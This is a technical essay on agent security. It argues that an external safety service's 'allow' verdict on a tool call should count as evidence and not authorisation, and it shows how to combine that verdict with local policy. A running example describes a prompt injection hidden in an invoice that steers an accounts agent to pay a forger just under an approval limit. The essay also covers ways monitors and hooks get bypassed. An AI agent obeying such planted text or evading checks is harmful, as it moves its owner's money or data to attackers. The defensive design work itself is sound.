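# Remote allow decisions in agent tool use: why an external safety service's approval should count as advice, not permission

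## What an external safety service does when an agent calls a tool

An external safety service is a program that checks an AI agent's actions from outside the agent, often on another company's servers. The agent consists of a large language model, the software around it and a set of tools, which are ordinary programs for jobs such as sending email, searching a database or making a payment. Just before the agent uses a tool, the service receives a description of the planned action and returns a verdict of allow, deny or ask, where "ask" means that a person must decide. Sometimes no verdict arrives, so the agent's owner has to decide in advance what happens in that case.

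An allow verdict from such a service is a remote allow. It is evidence that an action is harmless, from a checker that may catch things the owner's own rules miss. Permission, by contrast, is a decision by someone with authority over the money, mailbox or files at stake. Software can easily treat one as the other because both appear in a program as the same one-word answer.

The mistake matters more as agents gain more tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. The count covers only public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. A growing share of those tools take actions.

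### From the model's output to the bank

Suppose a company has an accounts agent that can read invoices, send email and pay suppliers. The company permits payments only to registered suppliers, and a person must approve any payment above 5,000 euros. These rules are its local policy, meaning rules that an agent's owner sets and keeps where neither the model nor an outside service can change them. The company also subscribes to an outside service that checks every tool call. An invoice for 4,800 euros arrives with a line in pale grey type asking for payment to a new bank account. The account doesn't belong to a registered supplier, and the amount is just below the limit that requires a person's approval.

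The agent runtime, the software around the model, sends the model its task, the text of the invoice and descriptions of the available tools. The model can only produce text, and part of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names the payment tool and fills in an account number and an amount. No money moves until the runtime reads this request and runs the payment tool with the company's banking credentials, which it does unless something stops it. The bank's reply then goes back to the model as more text. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* starts from the premise that controls belong in the software that runs the tools, because a model can affect the outside world only through that software.

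The enforcement point is where the software stops a tool call or lets it through. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, owners can program this point with a hook, which is their own code that the runtime triggers automatically. According to Anthropic's documentation, the hook runs after the model has written the details of a tool call and before the runtime carries it out. The hook receives the tool's name and inputs and can return a decision. An owner can also have the runtime send the same details to a web address, so that an outside service can review the call. If the hook returns nothing, the call still has to pass the usual permission checks.

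The service's verdict reaches the enforcement point as a few characters of data, and the code there determines its effect. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* states that Model Armor, which screens text going into and out of language models, returns a verdict to block, and the calling software has to do the blocking. Whoever writes the code at the enforcement point likewise decides how much an allow verdict permits.

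In security engineering, a trust boundary is the line beyond which a system accepts no data or decision without a check. The invoice and the verdict both come from outside that boundary. This is easier to overlook for the verdict, but the company does not run the computer that produced it.

### Planted text and the confused deputy

The grey line on the invoice is a prompt injection. This is text planted in content that an agent reads, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve it. The applicant can do this without access to the system.

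SQL injection, the older attack in that title, hides commands in data sent to a database, for example through a web form. Programmers can properly prevent it because a database can keep commands separate from data. A language model receives a single stream of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in distinction between instructions and documents. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection in the same way. He advises developers to assume that an attacker can directly use every tool the model can call, and to limit the damage with ordinary, predictable code.

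The underlying problem is much older than language models. Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), describes a mishap at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Engineers had given Tymshare's compiler, the program that translated customers' code, a licence to write files in a system directory so that it could store usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. A customer ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a valid licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

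Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one to use. He called it a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. Checking for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and blocking writes to the whole directory would have stopped people who had a right to write there. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. With capabilities, a customer could have the compiler write only to files that the customer already had the right to write.

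Like the compiler, the accounts agent has access that the attacker lacks. Whoever forged the invoice can't reach the company's bank account, but the agent can. Its payment request carries the company's valid credentials, and nothing in the request shows that an outsider's text prompted it. Surapani and colleagues describe nearly the same attack on an invoice inbox, where a user asks only for a summary and a message in the inbox triggers a payment. They treat prompt injection as a way around authorisation and propose comparing each action with what the user delegated. This comparison doesn't depend on anyone recognising the planted text. In the accounts agent's case, checking the supplier register stops the 4,800-euro payment, however innocent the invoice looks.

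Rules also have gaps. Suppose the grey line had asked the agent to email the suppliers' bank details to a stranger. Neither of the company's two rules covers email, so an outside checker might be the only thing that could stop the agent from sending them.

### What the checkers judge, and who runs them

Products that promise to protect agents do different jobs. Model Armor, which Google runs, is a content classifier that checks text for prompt injection, hate speech, malicious links and sensitive data such as card numbers. For several of these categories, the customer sets the confidence level required for a flag. According to Google Cloud, the classifier assesses each prompt or response without the surrounding conversation and does not decode text in formats such as Base64. It might well catch the grey line, but it cannot tell from the text whether an account belongs to a registered supplier,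 because that information is in the company's records.

A third-party threat detector judges the planned action. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* describes how the security company's AIDR product does this for agents built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Before a tool runs, AIDR receives the user's prompt, the recent conversation, and the tool's name and inputs, and answers allow or block. This context can let a detector spot actions that make no sense for the agent's job. Microsoft's Defender product makes the same kind of check. In Microsoft's example, a finance agent processes an invoice mailbox, and hidden instructions in one email direct the agent to search for sensitive information and send it to the attacker. Defender blocks the search before it runs. The example is a vendor's illustration, not a measurement, but the accounts agent's two payment rules would miss this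 sort of attack.

A third-party safety tool can run largely on the user's own machine. TechRadar's *'The agent itself has become its own entity to secure'* reports on AI Guardian, a tool from the security firm Bitdefender that processes prompts on the user's Mac and uses Bitdefender's cloud for selected jobs, such as checking a website's reputation. Its possible outcomes are allowed, flagged or blocked. Running the check locally avoids most network problems, but the user still relies on another company's software to get the answer right.

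An organisation's own policy engine judges a call against written rules. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced one such engine in March. The organisation writes the rules, Amazon's cloud evaluates them, and the engine refuses any call that no rule permits. In one of AWS's examples, a shop's agent may give a bulk discount only to platinum customers who order at least 50 items, with certain products excluded. The customer's tier comes from a login token that the model cannot alter. The quantity comes from the model's own tool call, so the rule constrains it but does not verify that it is correct. Identical requests always get the same decision. These rules can still count as local policy even though they run on Amazon's machines, because the organisation decides what they permit.

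One product can combine fixed rules with estimates. Since June 2026, the same policy feature can also call Amazon's content classifier, according to Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026). An owner who receives a single allow decision from such a combination should find out how much of it rests on each.

Some agents have a model review tool calls in place of the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier does this, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes. The classifier's approval replaces the user's click, so it is the closest of these checkers to granting permission.

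### Where the check sits

Even a very accurate checker cannot control an action that does not have to pass through it. An agent runtime triggers a hook on each tool call that the owner has chosen to cover, whatever text the model has produced. The hook does not run when content reaches the model by another route. In an example from Anthropic, a user mentions a file in a prompt with an @ sign. By default, Claude Code inserts the file's contents directly, without a tool call, so the hook that would have checked the read never runs.

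A gateway is a separate service between the agent and its tools. When an owner attaches a policy to AWS's gateway, the gateway blocks every call except those the policy permits. It also removes any tool the policy would always deny from the tool list, so the model never receives that tool's description. A gateway covers only the traffic that goes through it, so if the accounts agent's runtime also held a password for the bank, a payment could bypass the gateway.

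Surapani and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. A check near the model has more context but less power to enforce than a check near the resource. A gateway in front of the email service receives a valid credential and an outside address. Without extra information, it cannot detect that the message began with a stranger's invoice, so it must either refuse all outside mail or let this message through. They recommend checks at several places, which seems right for the accounts agent too, because a hook can supply the conversation and a gateway can hold the only password to the bank.

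The company could also connect the outside service as one more tool, say "check payment", and instruct the model to call it before paying anyone. This is the easiest arrangement to build, but it enforces nothing, because the payment tool works whether or not the model has called the checking tool. The model may skip the check, submit a different account number from the one it later pays, or call the payment tool even after a deny. The planted text can encourage all of this, for instance by stating that the accounts department has already cleared the new account. AWS argues that the model's plan is the untrusted part of the system, so it cannot be relied on to enforce its own constraints. Anthropic similarly defines hooks as making certain actions happen every time "rather than relying on the LLM to choose to run them" (quoted in Crosley, *Claude Code Hooks Explained*).

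A check that the model chooses to call can still be useful. It may lead the model to drop a bad payment before requesting it, much as better training does, and Surapani and colleagues consider such measures a worthwhile first filter. The owner can also keep the same checking tool. Claude Code lets an owner configure a hook that calls a tool on a connected server, so the runtime can run the check before each payment and refuse the call if the check returns "deny".

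## Deciding what local policy must settle, whatever the service says

A hook that refuses a payment when the safety service returns "deny" must also specify what happens when it returns "allow". The simplest code makes the payment on every "allow". If a company installs that code, an outside detector's output determines who receives its money, perhaps without anyone at the company having chosen that arrangement.

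A detector estimates whether a tool call looks harmful, but permission depends on whether this agent may take this action for this person and task. Surapani and colleagues break permission into several questions: whose authority the call uses, what task it is for, which chain of delegation it came through, which system it acts on and what limits apply. A detector can be right about harm without answering any of these questions.

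Suppose a plumber who repaired the office boiler sends the accounts agent a genuine invoice for 600 euros, but isn't on the supplier register. A detector that returns "allow" is correct, because the invoice is genuine. The company's rule still forbids the payment until someone in accounts has registered the plumber. A more accurate detector would also return "allow", so better detection wouldn't enforce this rule.

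Permitted actions can also look harmful. Each year the company's auditor requests every supplier's bank details, and the finance director agrees to send them. From the outside this closely resembles data theft, so a good detector might well return "deny".

### From "says" to "controls"

*A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) provides a logic for stating precisely what is missing. Its principals can be people, machines or communication channels. "A says s" means that principal A has stated s. "A controls s" means "if A says s, then s", and it records a decision to trust A about s. An access control list, the usual record of who may do what, is then a list of "controls" entries.

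Let *a* be the payment of 4,800 euros to the account in the grey line. Let ok(*a*) be the statement that this payment may go ahead, and let S be the external safety service. The simple code relies on this argument:

1. S says ok(*a*).
2. S controls ok(*a*). In full: if S says ok(*a*), then ok(*a*).
3. Therefore ok(*a*).

The allow verdict establishes line 1, but line 2 is true only if the company has granted the service that power. Otherwise, the conclusion doesn't follow.

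A small model proves that nobody can derive ok(*a*) from S's verdict alone. In the logic, "S says ok(*a*)" is true when ok(*a*) holds in every situation that fits S's statements. Suppose the account actually belongs to a forger, so ok(*a*) is false, but S's statements fit only an alternative situation in which the account belongs to a registered supplier and ok(*a*) is true. Then "S says ok(*a*)" is true while ok(*a*) is false. Deriving ok(*a*) from the verdict would therefore lead from a true premise to a false conclusion, which the axioms never do.

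Most detectors return a verdict weaker than ok(*a*), closer to harmless(*a*). For that verdict to permit a payment, the company would have to trust S about harm and also adopt the rule "if harmless(*a*), then ok(*a*)". Trusting S about harm might be reasonable after a good trial, but the rule would be a poor one for almost any company, because the agent could then pay the plumber and any other honest stranger who sent an invoice.

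The company's actual rule for small payments is different:

If registered(*x*), and the amount is at most 5,000 euros, then ok(pay *x* that amount).

The company trusts its supplier register to establish who is registered, so in the logic the register controls registered(*x*). The register has no entry for the account in the grey line, so the rule doesn't apply and the runtime has no basis for paying. The service's allow doesn't change this, because the rule doesn't mention it.

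The logic also covers second-hand approvals. Suppose the planted text had included a claim that the finance director approved the payment, and the model copied this into an "approved by" field. The runtime would then have the statement "the agent says that the director says ok(*a*)". Abadi and colleagues call this quoting. They distinguish it from acting on someone's behalf, which requires proof that the person delegated the authority, and they prefer that proof to be a certificate signed by that person. The director's approval should reach the accounts agent's runtime by a route that the model can't write to.

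### Refusal as the default

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles that security engineers still use. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is to base access on permission rather than exclusion. A system denies access by default and allows it only under conditions its rules specify.

Their reason is that an error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which people notice quickly, whereas an error in a mechanism that looks for reasons to refuse tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. If the accounts department forgets to register a supplier, the payment fails and the supplier calls, but if a detector misses a forged invoice, nobody complains, at least until somebody reconciles the accounts.

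The principle applies even to single lines of code. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) presents ScopeGate, a program that compares each tool call with the owner's rules. An early version checked whether a payment was greater than the ceiling. It let through NaN ("not a number"), a special value that computers use for undefined results, because NaN is never greater than anything. The corrected version permits only finite numbers between zero and the ceiling, so it refuses NaN.

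Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. A detector that examines every tool call doesn't meet this requirement by itself, because it checks for harm, not authority. Choosing which tools the model can use doesn't meet it either. Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose the agent's tools, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy and refuses calls that fail. Developers can add that check themselves.

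Without this check, a merchant can lose money. In Mellafe Zuvic's demonstration, a compromised model requested a change to the account that receives the merchant's money. LangChain's default code made the change, but ScopeGate, whose list contained one verified account, refused the identical call. The demonstration used a scripted model output and a mock payment system, so it shows how the software handles a bad call, but not how often a model would make one.

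As part of complete mediation, Saltzer and Schroeder also advise scepticism about designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If the accounts department removes a supplier on Monday, a runtime that relies on Friday's approval would still pay that supplier. The runtime should therefore check the register before each payment.

### What the service leaves out

A service may base its verdict on much less information than it receives. With each tool call, Copilot Studio sends CrowdStrike's AIDR detector the conversation and other context, such as the agent's explanation for choosing the tool and the results from earlier tools. According to CrowdStrike, AIDR analyses only the tool's name and input values, and it logs the latest message and the conversation history without using them in the verdict.

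If the accounts agent used the same connection, AIDR's verdict on the 4,800-euro payment would depend on the payment tool's name, an account number and an amount. These look much like the details of yesterday's legitimate payment. AIDR doesn't analyse the grey line and, like Model Armor, has no supplier register to consult.

Some allows are even weaker evidence that a call is safe. A customer can set an AIDR rule to transform sensitive content before it goes further, but Copilot Studio's interface accepts only allow or block for the whole call, so AIDR reports what it found and allows the call. A customer can also connect AIDR with the "No Policy, Log Only" setting, which records the agent's activity without applying any detection rules. A company that forgot it had chosen this setting for a trial could easily mistake months of logs without detections for approvals. By contrast, an AWS policy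 engine with no policies denies everything.

CrowdStrike documents these limits openly, and other services may analyse more. A detector that read the whole conversation would have a better chance of connecting the payment to a stranger's invoice, but it still wouldn't have the company's record of who may authorise what. Surapani and colleagues distinguish two maps of an agent's work, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where each piece of content came from, and argue that the decision about a tool call needs both. A detector that reads more of the conversation can help with the content map, but the authority map has to come from the organisation that granted the authority.

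### When a remote decision is the permission

Many organisations have software that requests permission from a remote program, called a policy engine, and obeys its decision. If this works for them, treating a remote allow as only evidence may seem too cautious.

Separating rules from the software they govern is a well-established practice. Open Policy Agent's *Philosophy* explains that this widely used engine does so to let the people responsible for the rules manage them directly. Its creators, who have joined Apple, describe the engine as a key component of the authorisation infrastructure for Apple's cloud services. In Cedar, AWS's open-source language for access rules, the permission question is "Can this principal take this action on this resource in this context?"

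*Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) provides a common interface for such engines. It defines how an enforcement point requests a decision and how a separate decision point replies. A reply of "true" means the request may go forward, and "false" means it must not. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body, published the final version in January.

These organisations are right to follow their engines' decisions, because the engine's authority comes from the owner, who wrote the rules and configured the enforcement point to follow them. In the terms of Abadi and colleagues, the owner has put "the engine controls ok(*a*)" on the list. This authority does not depend on where the engine runs. Open Policy Agent's decisions carry the same authority whether it runs inside the program it serves, beside it on the same machine, or as a background service. Likewise, a detector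 gains no authority from running on the company's own computers.

An owner can tell whether a remote service has real delegated authority by looking at who writes its rules. In AWS's policy engine, the customer's security, compliance and operations teams write them. The answer is less clear for a detector such as AIDR. The customer assigns a policy and can choose to block malicious activity, but CrowdStrike's detectors decide which calls count as malicious.

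Local policy must also settle who can change the rules. If a vendor updates its classifier overnight, the service may allow a call on Tuesday that it denied on Monday, even though nobody at the company decided to change anything. The agent must not influence the rules either. Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of the policy should come from a model's output, directly or indirectly, even if somebody prepared it before the agent started. Otherwise, the text that corrupts a call could also corrupt the rule that should stop it.

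The service also needs information about the user and the task. Gazitt and colleagues require each request to name a subject, an action and a resource, but further context is optional, so a request can follow the standard and still leave out the task. The values must also be correct. Gazitt and colleagues assume that the decision point must trust the enforcement point to send correct values, because the enforcement point is ultimately responsible for carrying out the decision.

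Agents make this harder because the model writes some of those values, such as the quantity in AWS's discount rule. *Getting Cozy with COAZ* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) introduces a draft method for turning an agent's tool calls into requests to a policy engine. In its example, an agent looks up a customer and the case number comes from the tool call, so the rule has to check that this user may work on that case.

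Finally, someone has to answer for errors. If the agent pays a forger, the company loses the money whichever program approved the payment. The company should find out in advance whether its contract gives it any claim against the service's operator, and who can investigate a bad decision. Surapani and colleagues place operational responsibility with the organisation that deploys the agent. They also want the person the agent acts for to be able to contest what it did. That is difficult when the service gives no reason for its verdict.

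The danger in delegating decisions to an outside vendor is doing so unintentionally. An owner can also delegate knowingly, and a small firm with no security staff may have good reason to do so for low-risk tool calls, since the vendor's judgement may be better than any rule the firm would write.

Owners can also use a detector's result as a condition in their own rules. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (AWS, 2026) announces a link between AWS's policy engine and Amazon's content classifier that works this way. A single rule can combine conditions on the user, the input, the classifier's score for a likely prompt attack, and earlier events in the session. Amazon's classifier produces the score, but the customer decides how much it counts and which other conditions a call must meet.

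### Sorting tool calls into three lists

To write its local policy, the company first lists every tool call the runtime can make, including calls that only read data. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) points out that text returned by a tool goes straight into the model's context, where a hidden instruction can steer the next call. The policy refuses any call that isn't on the list.

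For each call, the company notes the effect, the destination and whether the call is reversible. The effect might be reading a file, changing a record, sending a message or moving money. The destination is whoever receives the result, or the system that the call changes. A call is reversible if the company can undo it alone and in time to prevent the harm. Deleting a draft is reversible if the mail system keeps a copy, but a bank transfer is not if the company can only get the money back when the recipient agrees to return it.

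The same tool can appear on several lists, because the values in a call matter as much as the tool's name. Paying a registered supplier and paying a stranger both use the payment tool, but they need different treatment.

The "never allowed" list contains calls that the agent has no good reason to make on its own, and any call that would change something the other rules depend on. The clearest example of the second kind is adding a supplier to the register. If the agent could do that, an attacker could use planted text to make it register a forger on Monday and pay the forger 4,800 euros on Tuesday, without breaking either payments rule. For the same reason, the agent can't edit its own policy or turn off the hook.

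The "settled locally" list holds calls that the company can decide from its own rules and records, and a remote allow adds no authority to any of them. Some go ahead, and others wait for a person. A payment of 7,000 euros to a registered supplier is on this list because a local rule sends it to a person, whatever confidence the service reports. The OpenID Foundation (2026) has published a draft standard for such cases, where policy can't authorise an action until something else has happened.

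The "open to advice" list holds calls that the company is willing to permit within set limits, but whose harm depends on something a simple rule can't easily capture. The wording of an email is a good example. A rule can check the recipient's address, but it can't readily tell whether a friendly paragraph gives away another supplier's prices. In the notation used earlier, a rule for this list has the form:

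If eligible(*a*), and S says harmless(*a*), then ok(*a*).

The company alone defines "eligible". An allow for an ineligible call has no effect, because the rule requires both eligibility and an allow. Abadi and colleagues describe a similar arrangement as a joint signature, in which a system trusts two principals together but neither one alone. Millstone and colleagues use a related structure for written policies, in which the data owner sets limits on what any agent may do, and a policy for a particular agent can only tighten them. They prove that, under stated conditions, the agent's policy can't make anything possible that the owner's policy rules out.

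When it's unclear where a call belongs, the company should consider how much harm a wrong allow could do. The harm is greatest when the action is irreversible and the recipient is unknown, so the company should keep those calls off the advice list. If the company can undo the action in a minute, it can accept the service's mistakes and learn from them.

The table applies the procedure to the accounts agent. The company has added several rules to its original two.

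| Tool call | Effect and destination | Reversible? | List | Local rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a supplier or change a supplier's bank details | Changes the register that payments depend on | Yes, but not payments made in the meantime | Never allowed | Accounts staff make these changes |
| Change the agent's policy, hook or logs | Changes the controls themselves | Not reliably | Never allowed | Administrators make these changes outside the agent |
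| Pay an account that isn't on the register | Moves money to an unknown recipient | No | Never allowed | Refuse, whatever the amount |
| Send email to an unknown outside address | Sends information to a stranger | No | Never allowed | The agent may leave a draft for staff |
| Pay a registered supplier up to 5,000 euros | Moves money to a known recipient | Only if the supplier agrees | Settled locally | Allow if the invoice is unpaid and the day's total is within its limit |
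| Pay a registered supplier more than 5,000 euros | Moves more money to a known recipient | Only if the supplier agrees | Settled locally | A person approves |
| Read an invoice in the accounts mailbox | Brings outside text into the model's context | Nothing to reverse, though the text may influence later calls | Settled locally | Allow in the invoice folder only |
| Save a draft reply | Changes a company mailbox | Yes | Settled locally | Allow |
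| Email a registered supplier's listed contact | Sends information to a known recipient | No | Open to advice | Only about that supplier's invoices, with no attachments |
| Open a page on a registered supplier's website | Requests a page from a known site and brings its text into the model's context | Not if the request carries data | Open to advice | Only listed addresses, with no company data in the link |

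The grey line fails at the third row, whatever the service returns. The planted request to email suppliers' bank details to a stranger fails at the fourth row. The plumber has to wait for someone in accounts, which is a small and visible drawback.

Emailing a supplier's listed contact is the hardest entry on the advice list to justify, because nobody can take back a sent email. The company accepts the risk because the recipient is known and the rule bars attachments. A company that handled medical records might have a person review every such message. The lists depend on what losses an organisation can tolerate, so two sensible organisations may sort the same call differently.

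The rules must also be simple enough for staff to understand. AWS argues that this kind of policy works at scale only if people can reason about it more easily than about the agent's behaviour. Saltzer and Schroeder include ease of use among their principles so that people apply protection routinely and correctly. If ten harmless emails a day wait for approval, someone will probably widen the rule until nothing waits. A list openly presented as advice can be safer than a strict rule that staff soon work around.

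### Rules that nobody wrote

Local policy enforces only what someone thought to include. Millstone and colleagues built a system that enforces an owner's limits outside the model, and state that a human remains responsible for choosing the right limits. Software that analyses Cedar rules can find conflicting rules, rules that have no effect, and sets of rules that deny everything, but it can't detect that the company typed 5,000 euros when it meant to set the ceiling at 500.

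Refusal by default limits the damage from a missing rule. For example, a new tool that nobody has classified won't run. But refusal by default doesn't help when a rule permits too much. A dishonest supplier on the register could bill the company 4,000 euros for goods that never arrived, and the payment would pass every check in the table. The register confirms only who the supplier is. To catch the fraud, someone would have to compare the invoice with a delivery record, and the company has no rule that requires this.

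Calls that are each acceptable can also add up to a bad result. Ten payments of 4,900 euros would each fall below the approval threshold. Surapani and colleagues count limits on such accumulated effects among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. AWS's newer policy language supports rules that depend on earlier events in the same session, but such a rule would miss payments spread across ten sessions. The accounts agent's daily total therefore has to come from the company's payment ledger. Even then, an attacker who learned the limit could spread payments over several days.

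These gaps are the best reason to keep an outside service connected. Its operator may have seen similar attacks on other customers, and a classifier can respond to suspicious wording that no employee would think to prohibit. When the service returns deny for a call that local policy would have allowed, someone at the company should find out why. The denial may be a false alarm, or it may be the first sign of a missing rule. For example, if the service had blocked an email full of bank details before the company restricted outside addresses, that denial could have shown the company that it needed the restriction. Once the company has written the missing rule, it no longer depends on the service to recognise the next version of the attack.

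## Combining the service's answer with local policy

The enforcement point has two answers for each tool call, one from the company's local policy and one from the external safety service. They will sometimes disagree, and the code has to combine them into one decision.

A simple rule does this safely. Order the answers from strictest to loosest as deny, ask, allow, and take the stricter of the two.

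| Local policy | Service returns allow | Service returns ask | Service returns deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Allow | Ask | Deny |
| Ask | Ask | Ask | Deny |
| Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |

The 4,800-euro payment to the account in the grey line falls in the bottom row, and the 7,000-euro payment to a registered supplier falls in the middle row, so a remote allow changes neither result. The service has the most influence in the top row, where it can stop a call or send it to a person.

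### Why a remote answer cannot loosen the result

Let allow be 0, ask 1 and deny 2. The result is max(L, R), where L is the local answer and R is the service's answer.

1. max(L, R) is at least L, whatever R is. No remote answer can therefore make the result looser than local policy.
2. max(L, R) = max(R, L), so the result is the same whichever check runs first. With a second service, max(max(L, R₁), R₂) = max(L, max(R₁, R₂)), so any number of checks can run in any order.

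The first line holds regardless of the service's quality, even when the service is wrong or an attacker controls it. But it assumes that both answers concern the same call and that local policy always gives an answer, and both assumptions can fail in practice.

Likewise, max(L, R) is at least R, so local rules can't loosen a remote deny. If the service wrongly denies a legitimate email, the email won't go out.

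The order of the checks still affects privacy and cost. If the runtime checks local policy first and finds that the call is denied, it can refuse at once without sending the call's details to another company.

### Letting a remote allow replace a prompt

Under this rule, the service can add prompts and refusals but never remove any. Someone in accounts who approves forty harmless emails a day would still have to approve all forty, even with an excellent detector connected.

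A looser variant deals with this. The owner marks certain calls in advance, and for a marked call a remote allow turns a local "ask" into "allow". Only one cell of the table changes:

| Local policy | Service returns allow | Service returns ask | Service returns deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, not marked | Ask | Ask | Deny |
| Ask, marked | **Allow** | Ask | Deny |

The rows for a local allow and a local deny don't change, so the service still can't allow a call that local policy denies. But for a marked call, the result always equals the service's answer. In the logic of Abadi and colleagues, the owner has deliberately added "S controls ok(*a*)" for those calls.

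The row for a marked "ask" also matches the row for a local allow. The two settings differ only when the service gives no answer. A marked call then waits for a person, while a call that local policy already allows might run unchecked. A marked "ask" is therefore better for the "open to advice" list, where a call needs the service's allow to go ahead.

The mark should apply to the rule that requires approval, not to the tool. Suppose the company marks its rule for emails to suppliers' listed contacts, but has an unmarked rule that a person must read every email to a supplier it is suing. An email covered by both rules should still wait for a person to read it, because the service's approval counts only under the marked rule.

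With two services, the order of checking can matter again. Suppose one returns allow, the other returns ask, and the code applies these answers to a marked call one at a time. If the allow comes first, the result goes from ask to allow and back to ask. If the allow comes second, the call runs. To avoid this, the code should take the strictest remote answer and then apply the variant once.

The AARM scheme, which Posta describes in *MCP Guardrails with AARM and Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, has a "context-dependent allow" for calls that are denied by default. This default deny works much like a marked "ask" in the table, because AARM has a separate "forbidden" category that no context can change. In Posta's example, an agent wants to delete database records after the user has asked it to clean up test data. Blocking that deletion would be a mistake, and a checker with access to the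 whole session can detect this. An owner can get the same benefit by marking such deletions, and can keep "deny" for calls that must never run.

### Deny-overrides and permit-overrides

OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a standard for writing access rules, defines several methods for combining conflicting decisions. These include deny-overrides, where a single Deny makes the result Deny, and permit-overrides, where a single Permit makes it Permit. Taking the stricter of the service's answer and the local policy's amounts to deny-overrides with an "ask" decision, which XACML lacks, added between Permit and Deny.

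If the company combined its own answer with the service's under permit-overrides, the service's Permit would override the local Deny and the forger would get 4,800 euros. Deny-unless-permit would have the same effect, because it returns Permit if any policy does and Deny otherwise. A third method, first-applicable, goes through the policies in order and stops at the first Permit or Deny. If the company lists the service first, the service's Permit ends the evaluation before any local rule runs.

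Deny-overrides also has a gap when the local policy has no rule for a request. In XACML, such a policy returns NotApplicable, which deny-overrides skips. If the company installs a new tool and nobody writes a rule for it, the service's Permit alone decides the result. The proof above doesn't cover this case, because there is no local answer L.

The company should therefore turn "no rule" into a deny before it combines the local result with the service's answer. In XACML, it can do this by wrapping only its local policy in deny-unless-permit. This is safe because the service's answer is outside the wrapper.

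Under deny-overrides, OASIS lets software evaluate policies in any order because the order doesn't change the decision. The accompanying instructions may differ, though, because the software can stop at the first Deny. Similarly, if an agent's runtime stops at the first refusal, its log shows one reason for the refusal and may omit others.

OASIS's *XACML 3.0 Additional Combining Algorithms Profile Version 1.0* (2014) defines an optional method, on-permit-apply-second, that comes very close to an advisory allow. If the first policy returns Permit, the second policy determines the result. With the service first and local policy second, a remote Permit only passes the decision to local policy. OASIS designed the method for attaching conditions to policies. With just two policies, however, a Deny from the first produces NotApplicable, so the enforcement point must refuse everything except an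 explicit Permit.

### The argument over Linux security hooks

The developers of Linux have argued since 2001 about whether an added checker should be able to grant access as well as refuse it. That year the US National Security Agency presented its security system for the kernel, the core of the operating system. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, wanted a general framework that rival security projects could plug into. *Linux Security Modules* (Wright, Cowan and colleagues, 2002) describes the result. Just before the kernel uses an internal object such as a file, it calls a hook, and the security module behind that hook can let the access happen or refuse it.

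A restrictive hook can only deny access, whereas an authoritative hook can override the kernel's decision in either direction. With a restrictive hook, the kernel doesn't call the module if the kernel's own checks have already denied access. A restrictive hook thus follows the stricter-answer rule, with the kernel's checks as local policy and the module as the service.

The computer maker SGI wanted authoritative hooks. In *Authoritative Hooks* (November 2001), Cowan announced that the project would not accept them in its first version because the change was more invasive and made it more likely that a module would accidentally undermine the kernel's basic checks or that the framework itself would add a bug to the kernel. Cowan also feared that the change would put the whole framework's acceptance at risk.

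Casey Schaufler of SGI replied the same day that the three concerns were insignificant beside the "extreme limitations" of restrictive hooks, and that the project had compromised the product to make the sale (Schaufler, 2001). SGI was preparing patches for auditing and access control lists, and thought a restrictive framework might be worse for those patches than no framework.

Most of the developers' reasons were about the kernel's code. Wright and colleagues explain that the kernel abandons many requests as soon as it detects an error, so authoritative hooks would have needed many more insertion points. Moving all access decisions out of the kernel would almost certainly have caused security bugs. These reasons don't apply to an agent runtime, where a few lines of code can combine two answers either way. Only the worry that modules could undermine the basic checks carries over directly.

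But that worry is stronger for agents. A Linux module runs inside the kernel with full access to its memory, so an administrator who loads one has already decided to trust it. Wright and colleagues expected restrictive hooks to make it only somewhat harder for a module to grant access by mistake. The customer of an external safety service may never have decided to trust the service.

The restriction also made it easier to use several modules together, as Schaufler later acknowledged in a reply to corbet (2022), in *Authoritative hooks*. Without it, if one module allowed a request and another denied it, the kernel would have had to rank them, and the lower-ranked modules would no longer have been authoritative. Another reader pointed out that Amazon's cloud and Windows solve this by treating any deny as a veto. Schaufler answered that Linux already does this, and that a veto still doesn't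 let a module grant what the kernel would refuse. The current kernel documentation, *Linux Security Modules* (Smalley, Fraser and Vance), describes lists of hooks that the kernel calls in a configured order.

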